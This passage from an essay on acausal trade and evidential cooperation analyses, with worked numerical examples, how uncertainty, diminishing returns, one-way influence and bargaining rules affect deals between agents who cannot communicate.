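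For example, suppose everyone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that half of all agents want paperclips and half want staples, a 25% chance that all of them want paperclips, and a 25% chance that all of them want staples. Before Alice knows which she wants, she thinks any given agent is equally likely to want either. When she learns that she wants paperclips, she can rule out the all-staples universe. The mixed universe and the all-paperclips universe are now equally likely, because the second was half as probable to begin with but twice as likely to produce an agent who wants paperclips. She therefore thinks another agent has a 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, chance of wanting staples. By the same reasoning, Bob, who wants staples, thinks another agent has a 25% chance of wanting paperclips.

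In a large population, Treutlein's condition for type t to gain from a deal is

sum over other types t′ of P(t′ | t) × (what each agent of type t′ adds for t) > P(t | t) × (what each agent of type t gives up)

The additions and losses are both measured by t's own standards. This is the last section's large-group condition, with beliefs replacing head counts and everyone's choices fully linked. If Alice is certain that all other agents share her type, the left side is zero and she has nobody to trade with. If she is certain that a particular type doesn't exist, that type drops out of her sum, no matter how much its members could have done for her.

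With the beliefs in the example, Alice needs each staple maker to add more than three times what each paperclip maker gives up, since 0.25 × 3 = 0.75. Bob needs the same from the paperclip makers, so the product of the two leverages must be more than 9. If each side assigns the other a probability of 10%, the product must be more than 81. In the paperclip and staple deal the product is 6, so the deal fails once that probability falls below about 29%.

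Alice may also be unsure which of many sets of values the other agents hold. This doubt shrinks her gains less if one action can serve many of those sets at once. Nguyen, Aldred and Wasil give an example in *Cooperating with aliens and (distant) AGIs*, with a million agents and 100 sets of values, each held by 10,000 agents. Every agent can either take $1 for its own values or produce $3 to be split equally among all 100 sets. Alice has an influence of 0.002 over each agent who shares her values and 0.001 over each of the rest. If she takes the dollar, she expects her values to receive about $21, made up of her own dollar and one each from about 20 agents who share her values. If she produces the $3, only three cents of it goes to her values, but she expects them to receive about $30 in total, almost all of it from agents with other values.

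This example has a sharp threshold because the dollars don't lose value as they accumulate. If her influence over agents with other values were 0.0005, sharing would bring her about $15 and she should take the dollar.

### Square-root and logarithmic returns

When returns diminish, parties who doubt each other can give less rather than abandon the trade. Treutlein works this out for two types of agent, where agents of each type believe that another agent is of the other type with probability p. In the version with square-root returns, every agent has one unit of resources, and spending r on a set of values produces √r of utility for those who hold them.

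Suppose everyone spends a share s on the other type's values and keeps the rest for their own. For each other agent in the population, Alice expects

(1 − p) × √(1 − s) + p × √s

The first part comes from agents of her own type, who now spend less on her values, and the second from agents of the other type. Raising s by a small amount costs her (1 − p) / (2√(1 − s)) per unit and brings her p / (2√s). These are equal when √s / √(1 − s) = p / (1 − p). Squaring both sides and solving for s gives the best share to give away:

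s = p² / ((1 − p)² + p²)

At that share she expects √((1 − p)² + p²), compared with 1 − p without a deal. The two types' positions are symmetric, so this share is best for both of them, and the Nash bargaining solution, the bargaining rule Treutlein chose, also selects it.

In the logarithmic version, each doubling of the resources spent on a set of values adds the same amount of utility. An agent has r units, and spending one unit on a set of values yields no utility, since log 1 is 0. Alice now does best by giving away a share p of her resources and spending the remaining 1 − p on her own values. Treutlein calculates the gains for agents with 100 units and with a billion.

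| Probability of the other type | Share given, square root | Gain, square root | Share given, logarithmic | Gain, logarithmic, 100 units | Gain, logarithmic, a billion units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 41% | 50% | 70% | 93% |
| 25% | 10% | 5.4% | 25% | 17% | 30% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 10% | 3% | 9% |

With square-root returns, both the share and the gain fall roughly as the square of p once p is small, which is Armstrong's double decrease again. With logarithmic returns and a billion units, they fall roughly in proportion to p, because even a modest gift creates a lot of utility for the other type. An agent that gives away 10% of its billion units loses about 0.1 of utility by its own standards and creates about 18 by the other type's.

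A percentage gain depends on where the scale starts, which in the logarithmic version depends on what counts as one unit. Here, an agent with a billion units has a billion times the smallest amount worth spending. The absolute gain avoids this problem. When p falls from 50% to 10%, the absolute gain falls to about 3% of its former size with square-root returns, but only to about 18% with logarithmic returns and a billion units.

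Even with logarithmic returns, trade stops if p is below 1/r, because the other type's share would then be less than one unit, and one unit has zero value on a logarithmic scale. (Treutlein's text misprints this condition, but it follows from the formulas.) The cut-off is a probability of 1% for agents with 100 units and one in a billion for agents with a billion units.

Treutlein takes the logarithmic version from Eric Drexler's idea of "Paretotopia", a range of futures in which all parties see very large gains. Drexler (2018), in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, considers two parties who expect AI-driven automation to expand their resources a thousandfold. Suppose they start with half each and value resources logarithmically. If they split the new total evenly, each ends up with 1,000 times as much as before. A party that takes 90% instead ends up with 1,800 times as much, but its gain in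 utility is only about 9% larger than under the even split, and the other party still has 200 times as much as before. If the total grows by only 50%, taking 90% more than doubles a party's gain in utility compared with an even split, and leaves the other poorer than it began. So when the possible gains are very large, reaching a deal matters much more than getting the larger share.

Drexler's parties can meet and negotiate, but the same arithmetic applies to Alice when she isn't sure that the other party exists. It assumes that a logarithm fairly describes what she wants. Drexler (2024), in an essay also titled *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, notes that the formula values going from $100,000 a year to $200,000 the same as going from $100 million to $200 million. Most people on $100,000 a year would care far more about the first, so for them returns diminish even faster than the formula implies.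 For agents with impersonal goals, returns may not diminish at all, so that a second galaxy full of art is worth as much as the first.

### Why the first unit of help is cheap

These results rest on a general fact about optimization that the economist Robin Hanson named "marginal charity". Hanson (2012) observes in *Marginal charity* that people and organizations usually choose what is best for themselves, which differs from what would be best for everybody. 80,000 Hours' *Tiny steps towards an incrementally better world* (2013) explains the consequence with a meal: someone who has eaten just the right amount hardly cares whether she eats slightly more or less. A small step away from any such optimum makes almost no difference to whoever is choosing, but it may still matter to others. In Hanson's example, a developer who has settled on the most profitable height for a block of flats could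 add a floor at little cost to itself, and the public would benefit.

If the options form a smooth curve, an agent's loss from a small step of size x away from its optimum is roughly proportional to x², while the help it gives is proportional to x. Making the step ten times smaller makes the loss a hundred times smaller but the help only ten times smaller. Treutlein's square-root agents show the same pattern. An agent who gives away 1% of its resources loses 0.5% of what it could have achieved for its own values, and gives the other type 10% of what a whole unit would achieve for them. If it gives away 0.01%, it loses 0.005% and gives 1%, so its leverage (the ratio of help to loss) rises from 20 to 200.

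So Alice and Bob can get as much leverage as they need by making their gifts small enough. Some small deal is worthwhile as long as they have any positive influence on each other, and doubt only reduces the deal's size.

The deal may become too small to be worth making, though. 80,000 Hours says that marginal charity can't absorb many resources, because each further step takes a larger sacrifice and helps less, and thinks it very unlikely that it could effectively use more than 5% of a person's income. It also takes effort to find out where one's own optimum differs from everybody else's, and in which direction. This effort is probably much greater for acausal traders, since they have to work out what strangers in other galaxies want. Suppose that in Armstrong's model, each agent loses 0.01 by working out the terms. That is trivial compared with the 0.5 they could gain if they were certain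 of each other, but it exceeds the whole gain when q is below about 0.14. A larger population of the same types doesn't help, because every agent who reasons as Alice does loses the same amount.

Updateless agents would gain more, because they would not revise their beliefs when they learned their own types. In the example with three possible universes, each would give the other type a probability of 50% instead of 25%. With square-root returns, they would give away half their resources and expect to gain 41% instead of 5.4%. Armstrong says that allowing such deals could radically change acausal trade.

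### When even a small deal is not worthwhile

The argument from smooth curves doesn't apply if values are linear, meaning each unit of resources is worth as much as the last. Alice then loses as much value per unit from her first gift as from her hundredth, and her leverage is the same at every scale. If she and Bob can each turn one unit of resources into one unit of either her good or his, both leverages are 1, and the slightest doubt rules out a deal. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, consider mutual gains from trade especially unlikely between views that are linear and don't discount the future. They also suggest that great wealth makes linear values more influential, since people who have satisfied their other desires may turn to those with the most slowly diminishing returns. If so, a very rich agent may be a worse trading partner than Treutlein's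 logarithmic example suggests.

Linear agents can still trade if one product serves both. In Armstrong's ideal case on LessWrong, an agent who likes staples and an agent who likes green objects both make green staples. Suppose either agent could make 95 green staples with the resources for 100 plain staples or 100 plain green objects. Each would lose 5 units by its own standards and give the other 95, a leverage of 19. By Treutlein's condition, the two types could then trade if each assigned the other a probability of more than 5%.

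Such "hybrid goods", as Moorhouse and MacAskill call them, may be less common between similar values than one would expect. In their example, Annie and Bob both care about worship but disagree about which deity to worship, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie probably has more to gain from trading with Claudia than with Bob, because she and Bob agree that nobody can worship both deities at once.

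All-or-nothing options cause a similar difficulty. Marginal charity works when small contributions give Bob more benefit per unit of Alice's loss than large ones do. Alice can use a lottery to make her expected contribution as small as she likes, but a 1% chance of helping gives her an expected loss of 1% of the full loss and gives Bob 1% of the full benefit, so the lottery doesn't raise her leverage.

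The gains are also small if costs rise steeply. If the marginal cost in Armstrong's model is 100x instead of x, each agent gives only q/100 and expects to gain q²/200. Some trade is possible at any positive q, but even two agents who are certain of each other (q = 1) gain only 0.005 each.

All of these calculations also rely on Treutlein's assumption of *additive separability*, that each agent's utility is a sum of separate contributions. The assumption fails if returns diminish across distant places as well as within each one. Among the reasons for expecting large gains, Nguyen and colleagues list returns that diminish within a light cone (roughly, the region an agent could ever affect) but not across light cones.

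Suppose 50 agents want art and 50 want relief from suffering, and each has one unit of resources in its own part of the universe. If returns are square-root within each part and add up across parts, each side gets 50 when all agents pursue their own values. When all 100 agents split their resources equally between the two causes, each side gets 100 × √0.5, or about 71. But if each side instead cares about the square root of the total spent on its values anywhere, no deal can benefit both. Each side's total is 50 with or without the equal split, and any division that raises one side's total lowers the other's by the same amount.

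## Unequal influence and deals that run in a circle

The two-party condition multiplies Alice's influence over Bob by his influence over her. If either is zero, the two can't trade, even if each could help the other with little effort. Adding a third person might make a deal possible, with Bob helping Alice, Alice helping Carol and Carol helping Bob, even though no two of them help each other. Finnveden works out who should help whom in such cases, and when it is worth spending resources to learn more about the links between them.

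### How influence becomes unequal

Two people can have unequal influence even if they agree about everything. Suppose Alice and Bob both consider the same 100 equally likely cases. Both pay in 10 of them, only Alice pays in 40, and neither pays in the other 50. If Alice pays, Bob pays with probability 10/50, or 20%, and if she refuses, he never pays. Her influence over him is the difference, 0.2. If Bob pays, Alice always pays too, and if he refuses, she pays with probability 40/90, or 44%, so his influence over her is 0.56. Bob has more influence because he pays so rarely that his paying is strong evidence that Alice pays too.

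If two agents share the same beliefs, either each influences the other or neither does, because both influences are multiples of the same covariance. One-way influence requires the agents to know different things or to start from different assumptions.

In Finnveden's example, Alice, Bob and Carol know different things. They sit in a ring, and each can pay $1 to send $10 to the person on the right. Alice can send to Carol, Carol to Bob, and Bob to Alice. Before choosing, each is told whether the person on the right paid. Somebody has to go first, so one of them, picked at random, gets a report that depends only on a coin toss.

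Once Alice has heard that Carol paid, her own choice tells her little more about Carol. But she has heard nothing about Bob, so if she thinks he and she are alike, she has substantial influence over him. He has little influence over her because he has heard what she did. Neither is making a mistake. Alice keeps some influence over Carol because there is a one-in-three chance that Alice is going first and the report she heard is worthless. In a ring of 100 people, that chance is only 1%.

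Only Bob can send Alice money, so she should pay Carol if her influence over Bob is above 0.1, even if she has none over Carol. But if Carol refused and Alice pays anyway, Bob will hear a different report from the one Alice heard, which weakens the resemblance between them. Finnveden thinks Alice should probably pay after either report, since the argument for paying is the same in both cases.

The ring isn't purely acausal, because Bob sees what Alice did and might react to it. But unequal influence could also arise without this causal link. If influence depends only on what each agent believes, Finnveden sees no clear reason to expect it to be symmetric, since two agents may rely on different intuitions about how alike they are.

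### Paying the person who can influence you

Finnveden's next game assumes the unequal beliefs. Each of the three players has two buttons, one for each of the others. Pressing a button costs the player $1 and sends $3 to the corresponding person. Alice has an influence of 0.5 over Bob, Bob has 0.5 over Carol, and Carol has 0.5 over Alice. None of them has any influence in the reverse direction.

If Alice compensates Carol, who can influence her, the analogous action for Bob is to compensate Alice, who can influence him. Compensating Bob, whom Alice can influence, would not benefit her, because the analogous action for him is to compensate Carol, whom he can influence.

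| Alice presses | Bob's analogous action | Alice expects |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's button | pays Carol | −$1.00 |
| Carol's button | pays Alice | 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 |
| both | pays both | 0.5 × $3 − $2 = −$0.50 |

Alice pays Carol, Carol pays Bob, and Bob pays Alice, and each ends up $2 ahead. Alice gets nothing from Carol and has no influence over her. She helps Carol because she wants Bob to be the sort of person who helps those who can influence him.

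No pair in this game could make a deal alone, but the reasoning behind the product condition also applies to the whole ring. If each player can scale their contribution, the scaling factors cancel as before, and a deal exists when the product of the three influences and three leverages along the ring exceeds 1. Here that product is 0.5³ × 3³ = 3.375.

This means a deal can work even if one person's influence is weak. If Carol's influence over Alice is only 0.2, Carol expects to lose 40 cents on the original terms, and the deal fails without her. But the product is still 1.35, so other terms will work. Alice could pay $1.80 to send Carol $5.40, Bob $1.30 to send Alice $3.90, and Carol $1 to send Bob $3. Alice then expects to gain 15 cents, Bob 20 cents and Carol 8 cents. For large groups, each influence is divided by the corresponding influence within the group, as in the condition for two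 groups.

### Circles, ladders and endless lines

Oesterheld had already asked a similar question about who is *able* to help whom. In the Donation circle, each of six people can either take $2 or give $5 to the next person on a circular list. If they reason alike, each should give, because giving makes it more likely that the previous person gives too. Giving only has to raise that probability by more than 0.4, regardless of the circle's size.

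Ordinary reciprocity works much less well in long circles. If the six played repeatedly and each saw the previous person's record, they could all follow the rule of giving only if that person had given. A refusal would then travel round the circle and eventually hurt whoever started it. But one person who doesn't follow the rule is enough to break the chain, and each extra member makes that more likely.

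A line of people is a harder case than a circle. In Oesterheld's Donation ladder, everyone except the last person can give $5 to the next, and nobody can give to the first. The participants don't know their positions. On a list of 100, Alice has a 99% chance of having someone before her who could help her, so she should give if her influence over that person is above about 0.404.

If everyone knows their position, the scheme fails. The first person gains nothing by giving, so she refuses. The second person can foresee this, so he has nobody to influence and also refuses, and so on down the list. An updateless first person would give anyway. Oesterheld also suggests that people far down the list might do better by not thinking about the chain of refusals, since each can then still expect the person before them to reason the same way.

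Help therefore has to flow round a closed loop or along a line with no first member. The same is true when influence, rather than ability, runs one way. If the line has a first member, the refusals start with her as before, even if the line has no last member. Ignorance can substitute for a real loop, because each person's decision depends on whether she expects someone to be behind her.

This gives powerful agents a reason to help weaker ones. Oesterheld imagines a leader whose powerful civilization meets a primitive one and could destroy it for its resources. The primitive civilization can never return a favour. But civilizations hide from one another, so the leader can't be sure hers is the strongest. If she is merciful, that is evidence that the leaders of stronger civilizations will be merciful to her.

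Oesterheld thinks cooperators can safely exclude people who never cooperate on acausal grounds, since a cooperator loses nothing if everyone does the same. Excluding anyone else is risky, because someone who looks for a reason to exclude others has evidence that others are looking for a reason to exclude her.

Oesterheld also shows that, in a symmetric two-person game, Alice has more reason to help Bob the more strongly they are correlated, and leaves open whether this holds in more complicated networks. Finnveden's button game suggests that it doesn't hold in its simple form. Alice has influence over Bob but gives him nothing. She has reason to help Carol instead, because Carol has influence over Alice. In a symmetric game, each player has as much influence over the other as the other has over them, so the two directions of influence are easy to confuse.

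DiGiovanni's doubt still applies to a ring. A ring that passes through three sets of values needs three links between agents who want different things, and all three will be weak if agents are correlated mainly with those who share their values.

### Influence as demand

Finnveden compares this to a market. People enter a room with goods but no money. They can borrow without interest but must repay what they owe before they leave. Alice's goods go to whoever will pay the most for them, which depends on how much each buyer wants them and how much the buyer can earn by selling their own goods. Anyone who buys must also sell, so the money Alice spends must come back to her when others buy her goods.

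In acausal trade, Alice sells her help. Carol's belief that she can influence Alice works like a taste for Alice's goods, because it makes a deal that includes Alice's help worth more to Carol. In the button game, Carol buys from Alice, Alice buys from Bob, and Bob buys from Carol, so all the debts cancel. Carol's demand also strengthens Alice's bargaining position with everyone else. Beliefs about who exists work the same way, so Alice should give extra weight to people who think *she* is likely to exist, whether or not she is confident that they exist.

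*Universes can specialize* (Stein-Perlman, 2026) describes a similar arrangement. A universe well suited to making diamonds makes them for anyone, anywhere, who values them. In return, what its own inhabitants want gets made elsewhere, though not necessarily by those who value the diamonds. Competition also limits what a trader can demand. If someone far away would greatly value a particular QR code in Alice's universe, Alice can't demand much for making it, because every other trader there could make it too.

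The comparison is limited because one act can benefit many distant agents at once, which makes much of what acausal traders produce similar to a public good, such as a street lamp. Stein-Perlman suspects that the traders would come closer to adopting a compromise utility function than to buying and selling. They might also honour deals they would have made before knowing who they were, which could give weight to people with little to offer.

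### When evidence about influence is worth buying

Finnveden then lets each of the three players buy any of three tests for 10 cents per test. Test *a* shows whether Alice has complete influence over Bob or none. Tests *b* and *c* show the same for Bob's influence over Carol and Carol's over Alice. Each test's two results are equally likely, so each influence still averages 0.5, and the tests are independent. The players commit to a full policy before they test anything.

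| Alice's policy | Extra money she expects from Bob | Expected payment to Carol | Cost of tests | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay Carol untested | $1.50 | $1.00 | $0 | $0.50 |
| Test her own influence over Bob, and pay only if she has it | $0.75 | $0.50 | $0.10 | $0.15 |
| Run both tests, and pay only if both influences exist | $0.75 | $0.25 | $0.20 | $0.30 |
| Test Carol's influence over her, and pay only if Carol has it | $1.50 | $0.50 | $0.10 | $0.90 |

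Alice's only reason to pay anyone is her influence over Bob, so it seems sensible for her to check that she has it before paying. But if she adopts that policy, the analogous policy for Bob is to check his influence over Carol and pay Alice only if he has it. Alice then gains only if she can influence Bob and he can influence Carol, which has a probability of one in four.

If Alice instead checks Carol's influence, the analogous policy for Bob is to check Alice's. Whenever Alice can influence Bob, he finds that out and pays. When she can't, he may keep his money, but her choice wouldn't have affected the probability that he pays. Alice therefore saves half her payments to Carol without reducing what her choice is worth to her.

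Finnveden calls this conclusion "quite wild" and remains puzzled by it. It implies that Alice should never spend resources to find out whom she can influence, unless she would also learn something else she needs to know, such as who can influence her. Comparing this to a market makes it somewhat less puzzling. When Alice investigates how much other people want her goods, the goods go to those who value them most. Investigating how much she wants their goods mainly changes their bargaining power, and she can leave it to the sellers to find out whether she is a good customer.

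A test of this kind could gather facts about Bob. Alice may be sure that her choice is linked to the choices of people who use a certain method of reasoning, but unsure whether Bob uses it. The test could also represent further thought, if Alice doesn't know how strongly she would consider her choice linked to Bob's after careful reflection. Finnveden warns that the second interpretation raises harder problems, because standard probability theory doesn't handle uncertainty about logic or philosophy well.

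In a symmetric game the puzzle disappears, since Alice's influence over Bob and his over her rise and fall together. In the $1-for-$3 game, suppose a test will show that each player's influence over the other is either 0.5 or 0.1. If both results are equally likely, the average influence is 0.3, and paying without testing loses 10 cents on average. Testing first, and paying only if the influence is 0.5, gains an average of 0.5 × $0.50 = $0.25 before the cost of the test. So a cheap test can make a deal possible that would fail without it. If the favourable result has a probability of 80%, paying without testing is already worth 26 cents on average and testing raises this to 40 cents, so Alice should spend up to 14 cents on the test. Finnveden's follow-up, *Asymmetric ECL with evidence*, extends the condition for large groups to agents who can gather such evidence.

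### Evidence that destroys influence

When Alice estimates Carol's influence over her, she must not use her own decision as evidence. Suppose Carol thinks Alice will pay with probability 75% if Carol pays and 25% if Carol doesn't, an influence of 0.5. If Alice adds her decision to Carol's beliefs, both probabilities become 100% if she has decided to pay, or 0% if she has decided to refuse, and the influence drops to zero in either case. If everyone reasoned this way, they would conclude that nobody had any influence, and nobody would pay.

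Finnveden separates harmless evidence from the harmful kind with a *no prediction* assumption. For any two actions X and Y open to Alice, and anything O that Bob might observe apart from his own choice and its effects,

P(Bob observes O | Alice does X) = P(Bob observes O | Alice does Y)

where the probabilities are Alice's. The same holds for every other pair of agents. Nobody can see or foresee what the others do, so the only link between them is that they may be following similar reasoning.

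Under this assumption, a test may raise or lower Carol's influence, but it doesn't change it on average. Before the test, the probability that Alice pays if Carol pays is an average over the possible results, weighted by how likely each result is if Carol pays. The probability that Alice pays if Carol refuses is a similar average, weighted by how likely each result is if Carol refuses. The assumption makes the two sets of weights equal, so Carol's influence before the test is the average of her influence after each result. In the button game, for example, 0.5 is the average of 1 and 0. Alice may therefore help Carol more or less after a particular test, but testing doesn't systematically lead her to neglect Carol.

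The assumption rules out many cases, including the pair who share a temperament and lose their influence over each other when they examine their feelings. Although nobody's decision caused that temperament, the assumption excludes the case because Alice is more likely to observe that she is trusting if Carol pays. Real agents who resemble each other probably share many such traits, so it may be hard for Alice to know which facts about herself are safe to take into account. Prediction also changes the advice about testing. Finnveden thinks a player in Newcomb's problem should care whether the being is a good predictor, which is a question about her own influence.

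### Choosing a successor

Alice's links can also change over time. In the earlier example of successors, she sent one that always defects, because her choice of successor was no evidence about Bob's. Suppose instead that Bob is 40 percentage points more likely to send a cooperator if she does. Cooperating costs $1 and gives the other side $10, so she expects to gain 0.4 × $10 − $1 = $3 by sending a cooperator. She should therefore send one, even if the two successors are built so differently that neither's action is evidence about the other's.

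An ordinary evidential successor would spoil this, because it would consider its own links, find none, and keep the dollar. Alice wants a successor that acts on the links she had when she chose it, and Finnveden adds that it should keep investigating them. If it learns that Carol could influence Alice at that moment and another agent could not, it should shift its help to Carol. In deciding this, it has to ignore what Alice actually chose, for the reason given above.

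Suppose Alice can't bind her later self. On Monday, she can buy a test that could guide what she does on Tuesday. If it shows only whether Carol can influence Monday's Alice, it is useless, because Tuesday's Alice won't act on it. If it shows only whether Carol can influence Tuesday's Alice, Monday's Alice doesn't want her later self to act on it. She has reason to buy the test if it gives information about Carol's influence on both days, or if it shows that Carol can influence her on Monday and that somebody with Carol's values can do so on Tuesday.

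An agent like this may even prefer not to learn certain facts before committing to a deal. Suppose either Alice or Bob, with equal probability, will come to control 100 units of resources, and each values resources spent on his or her goals at the square root of the amount. Without a deal, each expects 0.5 × √100 = 5. If they agree that whoever gets the resources will spend half of them on the other's goals, each is certain to get √50, or about 7.1. But once Alice learns that she has the resources, the deal would only reduce her value from 10 to about 7.1, so she should avoid finding out until she has committed to it. Finnveden doubts that this problem is very difficult, but doesn't know a good general procedure for avoiding it.

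### Disagreements about the same correlation

All these calculations require an estimate of each influence, and people on the same side of a deal may disagree about it. Suppose Alice and her colleague Erin have the same values and must jointly decide whether to pay in the $1-for-$3 game. Alice puts their influence over Bob at 0.6 and Erin puts it at 0.1. Paying is worthwhile only if their influence is more than one third, so they should pay by Alice's estimate but not by Erin's. Soto, who holds that such estimates may have no correct value, has also considered how a coalition like this could settle its disagreement.

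Alice and Erin could look for another deal on which their estimates agree, but that only avoids the question. They could also average their estimates. The ordinary average is 0.35, so they should pay, but the geometric average is about 0.24, so they should refuse. Their decision would then depend on which average they used, and neither takes account of why they disagree.

Soto favours comparing the methods behind Alice's and Erin's estimates. Both used general methods for guessing the results of reasoning too complex to carry out. They can try those methods on other questions whose answers they can eventually check, and give more weight to the methods that do better. Ideally they would keep a running score so that they didn't have to start again with each new decision. A more thorough version would pool all their methods and all the evidence they have seen in a single reasoner from the start,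 because a method may look good only when its rivals are poor, but this would take much more work.

The proposal assumes that methods that succeed on checkable questions will also work well on questions nobody can check. Soto accepts this on the grounds that all learning relies on some kind of generalization. Learning more is also risky in practice, because it makes Alice and Erin more likely to work out what Bob will actually do, and then they have no influence over him. It may be impossible to learn some methods without also learning facts of this kind.

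Alice and Erin can talk, but Alice and Bob can't, so they can't pool their methods. They also have different questions to answer, since Alice wants to know what her choice indicates about Bob's and Bob wants to know what his indicates about hers. If they disagree, they may be able to use the disagreement. Finnveden returns to the symmetric game, in which a test shows whether each has an influence of 0.5 or 0.1, but now Alice thinks 0.5 is only 10% likely and Bob thinks it is 50% likely. They could agree that both will pay if the influence is 0.5. Ignoring the cost of the test, Alice expects 5 cents from this deal and Bob expects 25.

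But Alice would do better if Bob paid only when the influence turned out to be 0.1, while she still paid only when it was 0.5. She gives the low figure a probability of 90%, so she expects to gain 0.9 × 0.1 × $3 − 0.1 × $1 = $0.17. Bob still expects to gain 25 cents. If he gave the high figure a probability of 60%, he would prefer this version too, because his expected gain would be 50 cents instead of 30.

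The exchange has now become a bet, because one of them pays and the other doesn't, whatever the test shows. No single probability for the high figure would make both of them accept, because Alice needs it to be below about 23% and Bob needs it to be above 40%. Finnveden suspects that such bets require different starting assumptions and not just different evidence. The game theorist Robert Aumann proved that people who start from the same assumptions can't go on disagreeing once their current estimates are common knowledge. Alice and Bob each have to know that the other disagrees to arrive at this deal.

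## Choosing one deal among many acceptable ones

In Finnveden's asymmetric game, Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, and Bob can send money to Alice. If each player's choice has an influence of 0.5 on the other's, any transfer from Bob between $2 and $2.50 is worthwhile for both. Bob still has to choose a specific amount, and Alice has to decide whether to pay without Bob telling her what it will be.

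If the transfer is x dollars, Alice expects to gain 0.5x − 1 from taking part, and Bob expects to gain 2.5 − x. Setting these gains equal gives the $2.33 that Finnveden suggests.

The *Nash bargaining solution*, which John Nash proposed in 1950, is the outcome that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over what they would have without a deal. In this game the product is (0.5x − 1)(2.5 − x). It is zero at $2, where Alice gains nothing, and at $2.50, where Bob gains nothing. It peaks halfway between, at $2.25.

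The 1975 *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain from any deal both would accept. Alice can gain at most 25 cents (if Bob sends $2.50), and Bob can gain at most 50 cents (if he sends $2). At $2.25, each gets half of their maximum, so the two solutions give the same deal.

| Rule | Bob sends | Alice expects to gain | Bob expects to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
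| Equal gain per dollar given up | $2.24 | 11.8 cents | 26.4 cents |
| Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky | $2.25 | 12.5 cents | 25 cents |
| Equal gains | $2.33 | 16.7 cents | 16.7 cents |

These need to be expected gains, which already take influence into account. If Alice and Bob instead used the gains they would make if both were certain to do their parts, x − 1 and 5 − x, the equal-gains, Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions would all give $3, which is more than Bob would agree to send.

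Suppose Alice calculates that Bob should send $2.33, but Bob calculates $2.25. She pays $1 either way, so the mismatch only reduces her expected gain by about 4 cents. Bob's figure determines how the gains are divided, and any figure in the range is acceptable. But Alice's uncertainty about his figure can still prevent the deal. If she thinks that Bob, when he takes part, is equally likely to send $2.25 or $1.70, she should refuse because the average is below $2.

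### Why stability does not choose

Game theorists often narrow down the possible outcomes by asking which are stable. In a *Nash equilibrium*, a separate idea of Nash's, nobody could do better by changing only her own choice. This test rules out every deal between Alice and Bob, because each would do better by keeping the money.

Spohn (2007), in *Dependency Equilibria*, introduced another test to show how cooperation could be rational in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. A *dependency equilibrium* is a shared belief that gives a probability to each combination of the players' choices. Every choice with a nonzero probability must be at least as good for the player making it as any alternative, given what each option indicates about the others' choices. A later paper by Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus, also called *Dependency Equilibria*, keeps the usual assumption that no player's choice causes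 another's but drops the assumption that the choices are independent in the players' beliefs.

Alice's original beliefs in the $1-for-$3 game fail the test because they give a positive probability to refusing, which is the worse choice. She refused in 60 of the 100 cases that described those beliefs, although refusing was worth only $0.75 to her and paying was worth $1.25. Suppose instead that both players pay in a third of cases, both refuse in a third, only Alice pays in a sixth, and only Bob pays in a sixth. Then each has an influence of one third, and paying and refusing are both worth $1, so this belief is a dependency equilibrium.

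Certainty that both will pay is also a dependency equilibrium. If Alice is certain to pay, the probability that Bob pays given that she refuses is undefined, so Spohn's definition uses a sequence of beliefs that approach certainty. Suppose both pay in 99% of cases and both refuse in 1%, then 99.9% and 0.1%, and so on. At every stage, a player who pays gains $2 and one who refuses gains nothing, so paying is also better in the limit.

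The test is easy to pass because one suitable sequence is enough. If Alice and Bob each paid with a probability of 99% *independently*, refusing would be worth $2.97 to Alice and paying only $1.97. Those beliefs also approach certainty that both will pay, but they don't support paying. Treutlein proves that if the choices are independent at every stage of the sequence, only Nash equilibria pass the test.

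Mutual refusal is also a dependency equilibrium, as every Nash equilibrium is. Spohn (2003), in *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations*, singles out joint cooperation as the Pareto-optimal dependency equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, meaning that no other dependency equilibrium would make one player better off without making the other worse off. Pareto optimality is much less selective in the $1-for-$5 game, because every increase in Bob's transfer helps Alice and hurts Bob.

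Spohn proved for two players that any outcome at least as good for both as a Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium. Treutlein extends the result to many players who are unsure of one another's values, and to players who choose from a continuous range of options. The proof constructs a suitable sequence of beliefs:

1. Suppose there is a 99% chance that everyone follows the deal and a 1% chance that everyone acts as they would with no deal.
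2. If Alice does her part, the others are almost certainly doing theirs, so she can expect roughly what the deal promises her.
3. If she does anything else, that is evidence that the 1% case has come about and the others are acting as if there were no deal. Her best reply to them gives her only her no-deal payoff, because the no-deal outcome is a Nash equilibrium.
4. The deal gives her at least that much, so she should do her part. Raising the 99% towards 100% turns this into certainty that everyone follows the deal.

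Some actions may have zero probability in both cases. Treutlein gives these an even smaller but nonzero probability and assumes that if a player takes one of these actions, the other players act as if there were no deal.

Game theorists call such a result a *folk theorem*, after older results showing that a very wide range of outcomes can be stable when a game repeats. In the $1-for-$5 game, it allows every transfer from $1 to $5, since neither player ends up worse off than with no deal. This range is wider than $2 to $2.50 because the beliefs in the proof link the choices completely, so anyone who departs from the deal should expect everyone else to depart too. The test therefore gives no reason to prefer $2.25 to $2.33, and it even allows a $4 transfer that Bob would reject at an influence of 0.5.

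The same gap appears when the players want the same thing. Gold and Colman (2018) point out in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* that standard game theory cannot explain why players with common interests choose the outcome that is best for all of them. Suppose two people each choose "high" or "low". They get $2 each if both choose "high", $1 each if both choose "low", and nothing if they differ. Both choosing "low" is a Nash equilibrium, since neither would gain by switching alone. Alice and Bob's problem is harder because no transfer is best for both.

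### Why everyone has to use the same weights

The parties could at least insist on a Pareto optimal deal, one that cannot be changed to make one party better off without making another worse off. Insisting on this limits how they can reason.

Suppose Alice can turn one more unit of her utility into one unit of Bob's, while Bob can turn one unit of his into three of hers. If Bob gives up one unit, Alice gains three. If she then gives up two units to give him two, both end up one unit ahead. They can keep finding improvements like this until their exchange rates are equal.

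An agent who maximizes a weighted sum of everyone's utility helps others up to an exchange rate set by her weights. If Alice counts a unit of Bob's utility as worth two of hers, she keeps helping him until she would lose two units of her own to give him one more. If Bob uses different weights, he stops at a different rate, and they miss some gains from trade.

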